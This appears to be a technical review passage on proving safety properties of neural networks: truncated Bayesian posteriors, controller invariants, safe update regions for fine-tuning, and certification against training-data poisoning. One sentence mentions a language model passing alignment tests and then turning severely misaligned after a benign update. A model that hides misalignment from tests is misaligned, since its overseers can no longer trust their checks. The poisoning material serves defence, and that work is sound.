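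The guarantees above concern the exact average over q, but in practice users average over a finite number of draws. With two classes and a guaranteed average probability of 0.72 for the correct class, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a wrong decision to 5.5% for 30 fresh draws and to less than 0.01% for 100. This assumes that the attacker chooses the input before the draws are made.

If the company instead draws 30 networks once and always averages their outputs, an attacker can study those 30, and the guarantee for q no longer applies. The company can then treat the 30 networks as the whole distribution, use an ordinary verifier to bound each one's worst output, and average the 30 bounds.

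## Changing the posterior to exclude unsafe weights

The previous methods measure how safe a given q is. Once a set of weights is proven safe, one can also enforce safety by drawing networks only from that set.

Let C be a certified set of weights, such as a union of safe boxes, and let q(C) be its probability under q. The truncated distribution is

q_C(w) = q(w) / q(C) if w is in C, and 0 otherwise

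Every weight vector in C satisfies the specification, so P_safe is exactly 1 under q_C. The simplest way to sample from q_C is rejection sampling, which draws w from q repeatedly until w lies in C. This takes 1/q(C) draws per accepted sample on average, or about 1.09 for the two-weight network, whose certified boxes have a total probability of 0.919.

Truncation also changes the predictions. In the one-weight model f(x; w) = wx, the posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5. Suppose the output at x = 3 must be at most 3, which requires w ≤ 1. Half the posterior satisfies this constraint. Truncation lowers the mean of w from 1 to 0.44 and its variance from 0.5 to 0.18. The mean prediction at x = 3 falls from 3 to 1.3, and the variance that comes from w falls from 4.5 to 1.6. The model is now much more certain without any new data, and it fits its one observation, y = 2 at x = 1, worse than before.

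The change is small if C contains most of q's probability mass. Truncation changes the probability of any event by at most 1 − q(C), and the same limit applies to a class probability averaged over the posterior. If q(C) = 0.95, no averaged class probability changes by more than 0.05.

Someone who needs only one network doesn't need boxes, because they can draw networks from q and run an ordinary verifier on each until one passes. Boxes are useful when a system has to draw new weights many times a second and has no time to verify each draw.

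### Safety for unlimited time

At each step, a controller reads the current state x_t of a machine and chooses an action u_t, which moves the machine to a new state x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) studies controllers that are Bayesian neural networks and draw new weights at every step. If each draw causes a failure with probability at least p, whatever the state, the chance of surviving t steps is at most (1 − p)ᵗ, which tends to zero as t grows. With p = 10⁻⁶ and ten actions a second, the controller has at least a 63% chance of failing within 28 hours. Simulations can't rule this out, because each one ends after a finite number of steps.

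Lechner and colleagues therefore look for certainty. They truncate q to a box centred on the posterior means and prove the box safe with a positive invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves. The invariant I must have three properties:

- I contains every possible initial state.
- From any state in I, and with any weights in the box, the next state is also in I.
- I contains no unsafe state.

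The system starts in I, and if it is in I at one step, it is still there at the next, so by induction it never leaves I. The proof only has to cover a single step, for every state in I and every weight vector in the box. The proof also holds if the controller draws its weights once and keeps them.

For example, suppose x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t, x starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and any x outside [−1, 1] is unsafe. The controller applies u = −wx, where w has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.4. Truncating the posterior to within 2 standard deviations of the mean keeps w between 0.2 and 1.8. Each step then multiplies x by 1.2 − w, which is between −0.6 and 1, so [−1, 1] is a positive invariant. Without truncation, a draw of w = −1 could take the system from 0.5 to 1.1.

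Real systems rarely have such an obvious invariant, so Lechner and colleagues train a second network to find one. This network g has fixed weights, and I consists of the states where g(x) ≥ 0. After training g on example states, they use a mixed-integer linear program to search for a violation of the three properties. They make the constraints linear in the same way as Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, with extra variables for inputs that may be negative. If the solver finds a violation, they add it to the training data and train again. If the solver proves that none exists, I is a valid invariant, and they widen the box and repeat until the search for an invariant fails or runs out of time. Their printed algorithm returns "Unsafe" after a failed search, although the failure doesn't prove that the box is unsafe.

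They tested an unstable linear system and a simplified inverted pendulum, each with two state variables, and a collision-avoidance task with three. The controllers had one hidden layer of 16 neurons, and the invariant networks had 12 or 32 hidden neurons. When only the output layer was Bayesian, they certified boxes of ±2 standard deviations for all three systems. When all the weights were Bayesian, they reached ±0.5 for the linear system and ±1.5 for the other two. The searches took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes. Without retraining on the violations, only one of the six succeeded. (In the collision task as printed, some initial states are also unsafe, which would rule out any invariant. This is presumably a misprint.)

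The proof assumes that f is known exactly and has no random disturbances, so it does not apply to a real pendulum that behaves differently from the equations.

### Larger safe sets for control

Zeng, Yang and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers*, calculated how much probability these boxes contain, and compared them with safe sets from their own method for the same controllers:

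| System | Bayesian layers | Box of Lechner and colleagues | Probability | Central box of Zeng and colleagues | Probability | All their boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Output | ±2σ | 0.45 | ±2.0σ | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Linear | All | ±0.5σ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ | ±2.3σ | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Pendulum | Output | ±2σ | 0.45 | ±2.4σ | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Pendulum | All | ±1.5σ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | ±2.4σ | 0.20 | 0.82 |
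| Collision | Output | ±2σ | 0.09 | ±3.4σ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Collision | All | ±1.5σ | 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | ±3.0σ | 0.71 | 0.95 |

With a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹, rejection would take about 10⁴⁰ draws per accepted sample. (The stated network has 65 weights, which would give 8 × 10⁻²⁸. The printed figure matches 97 weights, the total if one counts the 32 weights on the inputs twice. Either way, rejection is hopeless.)

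For a single box, this is easy to avoid if the coordinates of q are independent. One can redraw each weight separately until it falls in its own interval, which takes 2.6 tries per weight on average for an interval of ±0.5 standard deviations. But the distortion remains. Truncation at ±0.5 reduces each weight's standard deviation to 28% of its original value, so the controller keeps little of the uncertainty it learned. Truncation at ±2 leaves 88% of the original standard deviation.

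Zeng and colleagues get larger sets by separating the safety of the system from the weights. They approximate the controller at the posterior mean by a polynomial p(x), then look for the largest γ such that the system is safe under any control between p(x) − γ and p(x) + γ. The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function B that is non-negative at every initial state and negative at every unsafe one. Wherever B is zero, it must be increasing along the system's motion. B therefore cannot go from positive to negative, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. The method works in continuous time, whereas Lechner and colleagues' method needs a system that moves in discrete steps.

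They then sample up to 5,000 weight vectors, build a box around each, and keep the box if every network in it stays within γ of p(x) at every state. Since all the boxes share one range of safe controls, the system remains safe even if its weights move from one box to another. This would not be guaranteed if each box had its own invariant, because a state that is safe under one box's invariant may lie outside another's.

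Zeng and colleagues report safe sets with probabilities of 0.95 to 0.98 on six further systems with nonlinear equations. The largest system, a model of a biochemical oscillator with seven state variables, has a safe set with a probability of 0.95. They remove overlaps between boxes with a step based on the 2020 work on probabilistic safety, and if this step repeats the error in that work's published code, the total probabilities are too high. The probability of the central box does not depend on this step, and is 0.58 for the seven-variable system.

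### When the network predicts the system

Both methods need the system's equations of motion. If these are unknown, a Bayesian network can learn to predict the next state from the current state and the action. Truncating such a network's posterior for safety would be a mistake, because its weights represent hypotheses about how the system behaves, and discarding the hypotheses that predict a crash does not make a crash less likely.

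Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, leave the posterior unchanged and work out how safe the controller is under it. Their specification is called reach-avoid: the system must reach a goal region within N steps without first entering an unsafe state. Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x at step k. At the last step, V_N is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere. At every earlier step V_k is again 1 in the goal and 0 in unsafe states, and in all other states

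V_k(x) = E[V_{k+1}(x′)]

where x′ is the random next state under the controller's action. The calculation therefore runs backwards from the goal.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so Wicker and colleagues divide the state space into cells and find a lower bound for each. For each cell, they choose a threshold v and search for weight boxes that are guaranteed to move every state in the cell to cells with a bound of at least v at the next step. This is the box method for P_safe, with the starting cell as T and the cells that meet the threshold as S. The starting cell's new bound is v · ηⁿ · q(boxes), where n is the number of state variables. The proof allows for random noise up to a limit, and the noise in each variable stays within that limit with probability η, which they set to 0.99.

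Suppose n = 2 and boxes with a probability of 0.9 send cell A into the goal. A's bound is then 0.99² × 0.9 = 0.88. If boxes with a probability of 0.95 send cell B into A or the goal, B's bound is 0.88 × 0.99² × 0.95 = 0.82. The bound shrinks with every step. With four state variables, the noise factor alone limits it to 0.67 for a state ten steps from the goal.

For three simulated vehicles starting near the goal, the average bounds were 0.44, 0.79 and 0.67, while 74%, 100% and 100% of simulated runs succeeded. Wicker and colleagues then adjusted the controllers to raise the bounds, which reached 0.96, 0.86 and 0.97. They also applied the method to a car with 25 state variables, but only for a single step.

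In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) chose the action in each cell to maximise the bound. This raised the average bound over all states from 0.19 to 0.71 on the hardest of three obstacle courses. Certification over 50 steps took six hours on 90 processor cores with only four state variables, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables.

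On one course, Wicker and colleagues compared networks trained by variational inference and by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Before they optimised the actions, the average bound was 0.40 with variational inference and 0.21 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They explain that variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty, which makes the bound higher. An overconfident posterior can therefore result in a better certificate than a more accurate one.

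The model also draws new weights at every step, although a real system's dynamics stay the same. Suppose that half the posterior predicts that a robot's motor will move it to the goal and the other half predicts that the motor is broken. A broken motor stays broken, so the probability of success is 0.5. But drawing new weights at each of ten steps gives the robot ten independent chances, which raises the probability to 0.999. A lower bound computed for the model can therefore be higher than the probability of success with fixed dynamics.

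### Putting the worst case into the likelihood

Truncation gives unsafe weights a probability of zero. A softer approach makes them less probable during training. In *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, Wicker and colleagues replace the usual likelihood of a label y with

λ · p_y(x; w) + (1 − λ) · min p_y(x′; w)

where p_y is the network's probability for class y, and the minimum is over all inputs x′ within ε of the training input x. They call this a robust likelihood and use λ = 0.25 in their main experiments. In place of the exact minimum they use a lower bound from IBP, as in certified training of ordinary networks.

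Suppose network A gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on an image and 0.1 under the worst perturbation, while network B gives 0.8 and 0.7. The usual likelihood is slightly higher for A. The robust likelihood is 0.3 for A and 0.725 for B, so over ten such images B's robust likelihood is about 6,800 times A's.

Wicker and colleagues then certified the averaged prediction of a finite list of sampled networks. For a network with 512 hidden neurons, they proved that up to 75% of handwritten digits were classified correctly under any perturbation of up to ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, they proved the same for about 50% of images with ε = 1/255. With the usual likelihood, they could certify none of the digits and almost none of the CIFAR-10 images, even though some of the digit networks resisted attacks well.

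Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the usual likelihood were more confident about unfamiliar pictures of house numbers than about the kinds of image they were trained on. Robust training reversed this for two of the three inference methods. It also made the networks less confident overall.

None of this makes P_safe equal to 1. Fragile weights keep some probability, and the guarantee comes from the check after training.

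### Is the result still a posterior?

Both approaches give up the original model's posterior, which was the reason for using Bayes' rule. The robust likelihood's values for the different classes also need not add up to 1, although Wicker and colleagues state that it is a well-defined probability. If the probability of the first of two classes ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 near x, the worst cases are 0.4 for the first class and 0.3 for the second, which add up to 0.7. One can repair this formally by adding an outcome that has the missing probability and never occurs in the training data.

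A more general defence is that an update rule doesn't need a likelihood. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, use what is called a Gibbs posterior:

q(w) ∝ p(w) exp(−L(w, D))

where L can be any loss. If L is −log p(D | w), this is Bayes' rule. They instead choose the worst loss that a small perturbation of the inputs can cause. On seven real data sets, the resulting posterior had a lower loss under attack than the ordinary one every time, by at most 3%, and a slightly higher loss without an attack on five. Sabanayagam and colleagues treat the robust likelihood as a separate idea, but its negative logarithm is also a loss, so the same defence covers it. The defence has a price. Doubling L makes the distribution narrower without any new data, so its width no longer shows only how much the data leave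 open.

For truncation the reply is simpler. If q is the exact posterior, then

q_C(w) ∝ p(D | w) p(w) for w in C

Truncating the posterior to C gives the same distribution as starting with a prior that excludes the weights outside C. This justifies truncation best for the maximal safe set H, which doesn't depend on the data. Lechner and Zeng place their boxes where q is concentrated, so the matching prior would have to be chosen after seeing the data. When q only approximates the posterior, truncating it does not generally give the best approximation to the truncated posterior.

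How much this matters depends on what the network is for. A controller's weights are a design choice, so an engineer may rule some out for any reason. For a network that makes predictions, excluding weights is justified only if the specification is known to be true of the world.

Galvão da Mata and Guo (2026), in *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction*, describe a case where it is. They learn small, fast models of physical systems, with a Gaussian posterior over the coefficients. Such a posterior always gives some probability to models whose solutions grow without limit, and the usual precaution is to simulate a few draws for a limited time. In many flows, the quadratic terms of the equations move energy around without creating or destroying it. Requiring this of the learned models puts linear constraints on the coefficients, so the constrained posterior is still Gaussian and has an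 exact formula. A matrix calculation then shows whether a drawn model stays bounded for all time, and those that fail are rejected. In tests on three equations for waves and fluid flow, every draw from the constrained posterior stayed bounded, while in some cases all the unconstrained draws diverged. The constrained models also predicted more accurately beyond the period the data covered.

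## Regions of weights in which every update is safe

A certified set of weights, in which every network has some required property, is useful even without a probability distribution over the weights. Suppose a company trains an ordinary network, with a single value for each weight, and later fine-tunes it on new data. If the new weights lie in the set, the updated network has the property too, whatever the new data were.

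Without such a set, an update can cause unintended damage. Networks that learn a new task often get worse at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Tests before the update don't rule out such damage. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that a language model can pass all standard black-box alignment tests and then become severely misaligned after a single benign update. Tests after the update can catch the problem, but they have to be repeated for every update and need the old data, which may be private or no longer exist.

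Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, therefore look for a safe update region before the update takes place. (Their term is "locally invariant domain".) Let φ(w; x, y) measure how badly the network with weights w does on the input x with label y. A safe update region R is a connected set that contains the trained weights and satisfies

E[φ(w; x, y)] ≤ δ for every w in R

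The average is over the population that the original data came from. If φ is 1 for a misclassified input and 0 otherwise, δ = 0.1 means that every network in R has an accuracy of at least 90% on the original task. A network may fail on some inputs as long as its average φ is at most δ, whereas a single failure anywhere in T excluded it from the safe set H.

### Clamping an update

Any fine-tuning method becomes safe if its result is then projected into R, meaning moved to the nearest point of R. If R is a box, projection clamps each weight to its interval. For example, if a weight's interval is [0.1, 0.4] and fine-tuning sets it to 0.55, projection changes it to 0.4. The guarantee holds even if someone chose the new data maliciously. Projection restricts where training can end without predicting where unconstrained training would end.

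The definition includes no requirement for the new task. A region that contains only the trained weights is valid, but no learning is possible within it, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest region they can certify.

A smaller safe box can be more useful than the largest one. The two-weight network from earlier is safe if w₁w₂ never exceeds 1 where both weights are positive. If training ended at (0.5, 0.5), the largest safe box centred there is [0, 1] × [0, 1], with an area of 1. Suppose the new task requires w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.4. This update is safe because the product is 0.6, but clamping to the box changes it to (1, 0.4). The box [−0.5, 1.5] × [0.33, 0.67] is also safe and would allow the update, although its area is only 0.67.

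When a network learns several tasks in sequence, the method computes a box for each task and keeps later training inside the intersection of the boxes, which is also a box. The current weights lie in all the boxes, so the intersection is never empty, but it can become too small for the network to learn anything.

### Growing the box

To find a large box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use IBP with intervals for the weights, as in the proofs of probabilistic safety, and single points for the inputs. For each labelled example, IBP gives an upper bound on φ over the whole box. Let B(R) be the average of these bounds. The problem is then to maximise the size of R subject to B(R) ≤ δ, which a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 turns into

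L(R, λ) = size(R) + λ (δ − B(R))

The search alternates between two steps. It first adjusts λ, raising it if B(R) exceeds δ and lowering it otherwise. It then moves the ends of all the intervals a little in the direction that increases L. When λ is large, the penalty dominates and the box shrinks; when λ is small, the box grows. (The printed update rules have both signs reversed.)

Accuracy jumps as the weights change, so it has no useful gradient, and the search instead uses the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The search does not guarantee that its last box meets the constraint, so a final check applies IBP once more. This check counts an example as correct only if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class. The proof depends only on this check, so a bad search can produce a small box but cannot make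 the certificate false.

B(R) is pessimistic because it can use different weights for different examples. As in the circle example, certified accuracy can fall to 0 even if each network is 99% accurate, because the networks can fail on different inputs.

In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room for the next task appeared early. The search seems to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output while leaving those of the more important weights narrow. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save a box every few steps and certify each one. During later training, they clamp the weights to the nearest saved box or to the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch.

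### The earlier method, InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a method, InterContiNet, that gives each task a box inside the previous task's box. The method first trains the centre of the new box in the ordinary way, while keeping it inside the old box. It then sets every interval to the largest width that fits inside the old box and shrinks the intervals until the certified accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the ordinary accuracy. If the ordinary accuracy is 95.3% and the fraction is 0.95, the certified accuracy is about 90.5%.

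InterContiNet starts with a box that is probably unsafe and stops at the first one that passes, while the newer method tries to find the largest safe box. InterContiNet also estimates certified accuracy from a running average over the last few batches, and its printed algorithm has no final check on the whole data set.

On handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each, InterContiNet reached these average accuracies (in per cent) after the last task:

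| What the network must do | Plain training | Best other method | InterContiNet | All tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell two digits apart, knowing the task | 96.3 | 97.0 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| Tell odd from even | 64.6 | 84.4 | 77.8 | 99.0 |
| Name the digit | 19.0 | 49.4 | 40.7 | 98.5 |

The other methods in the comparison, such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC), discourage forgetting but provide no guarantees. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

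For CIFAR-10, Wołczyk and colleagues set the fraction to 0.1, so the method guaranteed only a tenth of the original accuracy. The learning rate for the box's width ranged from 1,000 in one experiment to 10⁻²⁰ in another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute this range to numerical instability caused by IBP's loose bounds on even moderately large networks.

A successor, *HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024), puts the intervals in a low-dimensional space and uses a second network to translate them into intervals for the weights. It claims theoretical guarantees against forgetting, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues consider it not strictly sound, because it places no hard limits on changes to the second network.

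### From the sample to the population

The final check covers the examples in a sample, while the definition of R concerns the whole population. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that they compute their guarantees on the training set. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues close the gap with Hoeffding's inequality. For N independent examples and a confidence of 1 − β, they subtract

√( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

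from the certified accuracy. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, this is about 0.015, so a guarantee of 90% on the population requires 91.5% on the sample. With 200 examples it is 0.107.

One application of Hoeffding's inequality covers all of the infinitely many networks in R if R was fixed before anyone looked at the sample. Let w* be the network in R with the lowest accuracy on the population. The inequality holds for a single network chosen independently of the sample, and w* qualifies because it depends only on R. Its accuracy on the sample is at least the certified minimum, so its accuracy on the population is at least that minimum minus 0.015. Every other network in R does at least as well on the population. The correction therefore stays the same however many updates follow, even if someone chooses them after seeing the sample. Testing each updated model on the same sample would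 need a larger correction as the number of updates grew.

If the search for R used the same sample, w* depends on the sample and the argument fails. For example, in a text classifier with one weight per word, the sample places no limit on the weight of a word that never occurs in it, so the search can widen that weight's interval indefinitely without losing any certified accuracy. If 5% of new texts each contain one such word, and each of these words occurs only in texts of one class, then some network in R misclassifies all of these texts, although the certified accuracy on the sample may be 100%.

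The published procedure does not prevent this. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ask for examples held out while the weights were trained, but those examples must also play no part in choosing R. Their optimisation problem and final check use the same examples, and their printed algorithm passes the first task's training set to the search. As written, the procedure proves a minimum accuracy on those examples, not on the population.

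An easy fix is to find the box with one part of the data and certify it with another part, untouched until then. If the search saves ten boxes, as the settings for the digits imply, dividing β by ten covers all of them and raises the correction for 10,000 examples only from 0.015 to 0.019. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, enforce a similar rule in a different setting. They certify that an update changed a model's decisions only on a declared kind of input. The developer has to commit to that declaration before training by publishing a cryptographic hash of it, so that it can't be written afterward to fit whatever changed.

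Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, generalize from the sample to the population without held-out data. They bound the expected gap between performance on training data and on new data by proving how much the trained model could change if some training examples were replaced.

### What the experiments certified

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also started with the digits, using a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. All the continual learning methods did well when the network was given the identity of the task. When it had to identify the digit without this information, accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, but the new method remained competitive with methods that provide no guarantees.

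How much a guaranteed network can still learn depends heavily on the shape of the box. In a test with two tasks that required the network to identify digits, an ordinary large box allowed only 20% accuracy on the second task. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first task raised this to 39%. Using a little data from the second task in advance to freeze the 82.5% of weights that mattered least to it gave the best result, 73%, because the search could use the permitted loss of accuracy to give the other weights more room. Results for these improved boxes varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 percentage points.

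Keeping some old data also helped, because the method can then compute a new box around the current weights whenever the old one prevents learning. But the new box may extend beyond the old one, so the original guarantee about all future updates no longer holds, and the new guarantee depends on the stored examples. The method draws 200 examples per task, and at that sample size the correction of 0.107 is substantial.

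Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and 16 for plain training. Searching for the box took 13 of the 43 seconds.

For CIFAR-10, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on the first task, then updated only its final classifier. Their method was consistently more accurate than the others at telling animals from vehicles, though its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the others achieved in practice. Naming the object remained very hard for every method.

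The last experiments used language models from several companies to turn texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Training changed only a linear classifier that took the embeddings as input. For hate speech, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained the classifier on one collection of online comments, certified a box for it, and then fine-tuned it on five other collections. For sentiment, they started with English reviews and moved to other languages. In both cases they report useful guarantees for the original task, and accuracy on the new task was often close to that of EWC and occasionally better.

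A linear classifier is the easiest case for IBP because each weight affects only one score, which makes the bounds for each example exact. The statistical correction needs more care because the guarantee was for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. If only 1,000 of 10,000 comments are hateful, treating each class separately at a joint confidence of 99% gives a correction of about 0.034 instead of 0.015.

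### Why the early layers barely move

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network can become effectively frozen. This happens because, under IBP, the errors in one layer add up in the next. Suppose each neuron receives 100 values through weights of ±0.1. If each incoming interval has radius r, the interval for the weighted sum has radius 100 × 0.1 × r = 10r. After three such layers, the radius can be 1,000r.

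An interval in the first layer therefore uses up far more of the permitted change in the output than an equally wide interval in the last layer. A search that maximises the size of the box will make the intervals in the early layers very narrow, even if many changes to those layers' weights would be harmless.

This limits what the results show about language models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a model with a safe region, so that customers could fine-tune it without undoing its alignment. Checking that a customer's weights lie in a box would be simple. But their experiments certify only a classifier with at most a few thousand weights per class, while the underlying language model stays fixed. With IBP, a certified box for all the weights of a large language model would probably be too narrow in most layers to be useful. The developer would also need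 a measurable definition of alignment, and accuracy on labelled texts measures only a small part of what a text-generating model can do.

A whole language model can be kept inside a box during training, as long as the box doesn't have to guarantee behaviour. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *In-Cell Learning* with up to 24 billion weights. They started from models that store each weight in four bits, rounded to one of 16 levels. New training could move a weight only within the interval that rounds to the same level, so rounding the updated model again recovers the released file exactly. But they state that the original model's validation does not carry over to the updated one, and some networks in the box are useless. After one failed training run, clamping put every weight back in its interval, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 2.1 million,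 compared with the tens or lower typical of a working model.

Guarantees about the behaviour of whole language models currently come from testing each update separately after training. Usama and Qadir tested models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, mainly on multiple-choice questions. Ordinary updates were meant to change decisions within a declared scope, such as one domain or policy, but only about 7% to 36% of the decisions they changed fell within it. When training also penalised departures from the old model's decisions on other questions, a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled questions were enough to certify that at most 5% of decisions outside the scope had changed. No update passed the test for open-ended chat.

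### Safe updates for agents

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a controller that learns from rewards. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies safe update regions to policies. The SafeAdapt method requires a finite list of states and a rule that identifies every action that could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. A state is critical if it has at least one such action. The policy is safe if its preferred action is safe in every critical state.

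The preferred action can change abruptly as the weights change, so the search for a box again uses a smoother quantity, the total probability that the policy gives to the safe actions. If a state has m safe actions and this total exceeds m/(1 + m), the preferred action is safe, because at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(1 + m) and all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With three safe actions, for example, the total must exceed 0.75. SafeAdapt sets the threshold using the largest m in any critical state, proves with IBP that the total exceeds it throughout a box around the trained weights, and clamps the weights to that box after every training step.

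The guarantee needs no statistical correction because the proof covers every critical state, not just a sample. The proof assumes that every critical state has a safe action and that the agent always takes the action its policy makes most probable. An agent that sampled its actions from the policy could still take an unsafe one.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two grid games. In Frozen Lake an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and in Poisoned Apple it has to collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones. The holes or apples moved between the first and second task. The table gives averages over ten runs, in per cent.

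| Game | Training on the second task | Critical states safe in first task | Safe episodes in first task | Success in second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | Unconstrained | 88 | 10 | 100 |
| | EWC | 94 | 60 | 100 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Frozen Lake, 8×8 | Unconstrained | 49 | 0 | 100 |
| | EWC | 79 | 12 | 100 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | Unconstrained | 93 | 100 | 100 |
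| | EWC | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the larger Frozen Lake map, SafeAdapt's constraint caused it to fail the second task in some runs. In Poisoned Apple, the other methods lost safety only in states that their agents did not reach. Frozen Lake may also be easier than it looks, because the policy receives an input that identifies the task. If that input is zero in the first task, changing the weights attached to it cannot affect the policy's behavior in that task.

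These games are small enough for a simpler method. An 8×8 lake has only 64 positions, so a program could test the policy in every critical state after each training step and undo any step that made the policy unsafe. This would give the same certainty without confining the weights to a box. A region should help most when there are too many states to test repeatedly, but SafeAdapt has to go through all the critical states to build its region. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous and infinite state spaces to future work.

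## Certifying the training process

Clamping keeps training inside a region already proved safe. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) instead let training run as usual. Their method computes a box that contains every possible result of training, then checks whether all the networks in the box have the required property.

A training run is a function. It takes a data set D and returns one weight vector A(D), which also depends on the architecture, the starting weights, the order of the examples, the learning rate and the number of steps. Let 𝒯(D) contain the permitted alterations of D, for example all data sets that differ from D in at most k examples. The reachable set of training is

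R = { A(D′) : D′ in 𝒯(D) }

Usually only the data vary. Sosnin and his co-authors put each altered example in the original's place in its batch and fix everything else, including the random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. A certificate for one seed therefore does not apply to a run with another seed.

For small data sets, one can sometimes find R by brute force. If D has 128 examples and an attacker can flip one label, training 129 models covers every case. But there are about 230 trillion ways to flip ten labels, and infinitely many ways to change the pixels of an image slightly. The alternative is to compute a larger set, usually a box, that certainly contains R.

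This box has to contain all of R, whereas an algorithm for probabilistic safety can discard boxes that fail. If the proof fails, the cause may be a weight vector in the box that training could never reach, but one cannot simply remove that vector.

### Two meanings of "certified training"

Training-time certification means proving a property of everything in R. Certified training, by contrast, normally means training a network so that it is easier to verify later, as Gowal and colleagues did by keeping its interval bounds small. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the resulting networks are usually much less accurate on unaltered inputs. Certified training also does not limit how much altered training data could change the weights.

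Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz warn about this confusion in *FullCert* (2024), but they also use "certified training" for their own training-time method. The full title of their second paper on the subject, *MIBP-Cert* (2024), also uses the phrase to mean training-time certification.

### One step of Abstract Gradient Training

The method from the 2024 work on poisoning is called Abstract Gradient Training. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, extended it to more kinds of alteration. It follows ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which takes a batch of b examples, averages the gradients of their losses, and moves the weights by α times this average in the opposite direction. Alongside the ordinary weights, the method keeps an interval for each one:

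1. At the start, every interval has width zero, because the starting weights are fixed.
2. For each example in the batch, IBP bounds the network's outputs over the whole weight box. The same interval arithmetic then runs backwards through the layers and bounds every coordinate of that example's gradient.
3. For each weight, the method combines these bounds into an interval [g_L, g_U] for the average gradient, allowing for the worst effect of k altered examples.
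4. An old interval [w_L, w_U] becomes [w_L − αg_U, w_U − αg_L].
5. The next batch starts from the new intervals.

Step 2 covers alterations in earlier batches, because their effects are already in the weight box. Step 3 adds the alterations in the current batch. If an attacker can remove k examples, the average gradient for a weight is highest when the k examples with the lowest gradients are missing. If the attacker can replace examples with anything, a new example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so training has to clip each coordinate of every example's gradient to [−κ, κ]. A new example then contributes at most κ. For small changes to existing examples, the method computes a second, wider gradient interval for each example and uses it for the k examples where it changes the bound most.

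Suppose a batch has four examples, whose gradients for one weight lie in [0.3, 0.5], [0.1, 0.2], [−0.2, −0.1] and [−0.6, −0.4]. The weight lies in [1, 1.02], α is 0.1 and κ is 1.

| Alteration in this batch | Average gradient | New interval for the weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | [−0.100, 0.050] | [0.995, 1.030] |
| One example removed | [−0.233, 0.200] | [0.980, 1.043] |
| One example replaced | [−0.425, 0.400] | [0.960, 1.063] |

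The interval grows even when nobody alters this batch, because the weight and its gradients were already uncertain.

The method makes two simplifications that keep the result sound but widen the box. It chooses the worst k examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to choose the same k for all of them. It also allows k alterations in every batch, so a certificate for k altered examples in the whole data set covers a much stronger attacker than it needs to. Larger batches narrow the box because k examples have less effect on each batch. With IBP, the computation usually adds less than twice the time of ordinary training.

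### The final check

After the last training step, the method passes each test input through the final weight box, as in Bayesian verification. If this proves that the predicted class always scores highest, no permitted alteration of the training data can change the prediction. The certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which this holds and the prediction is correct.

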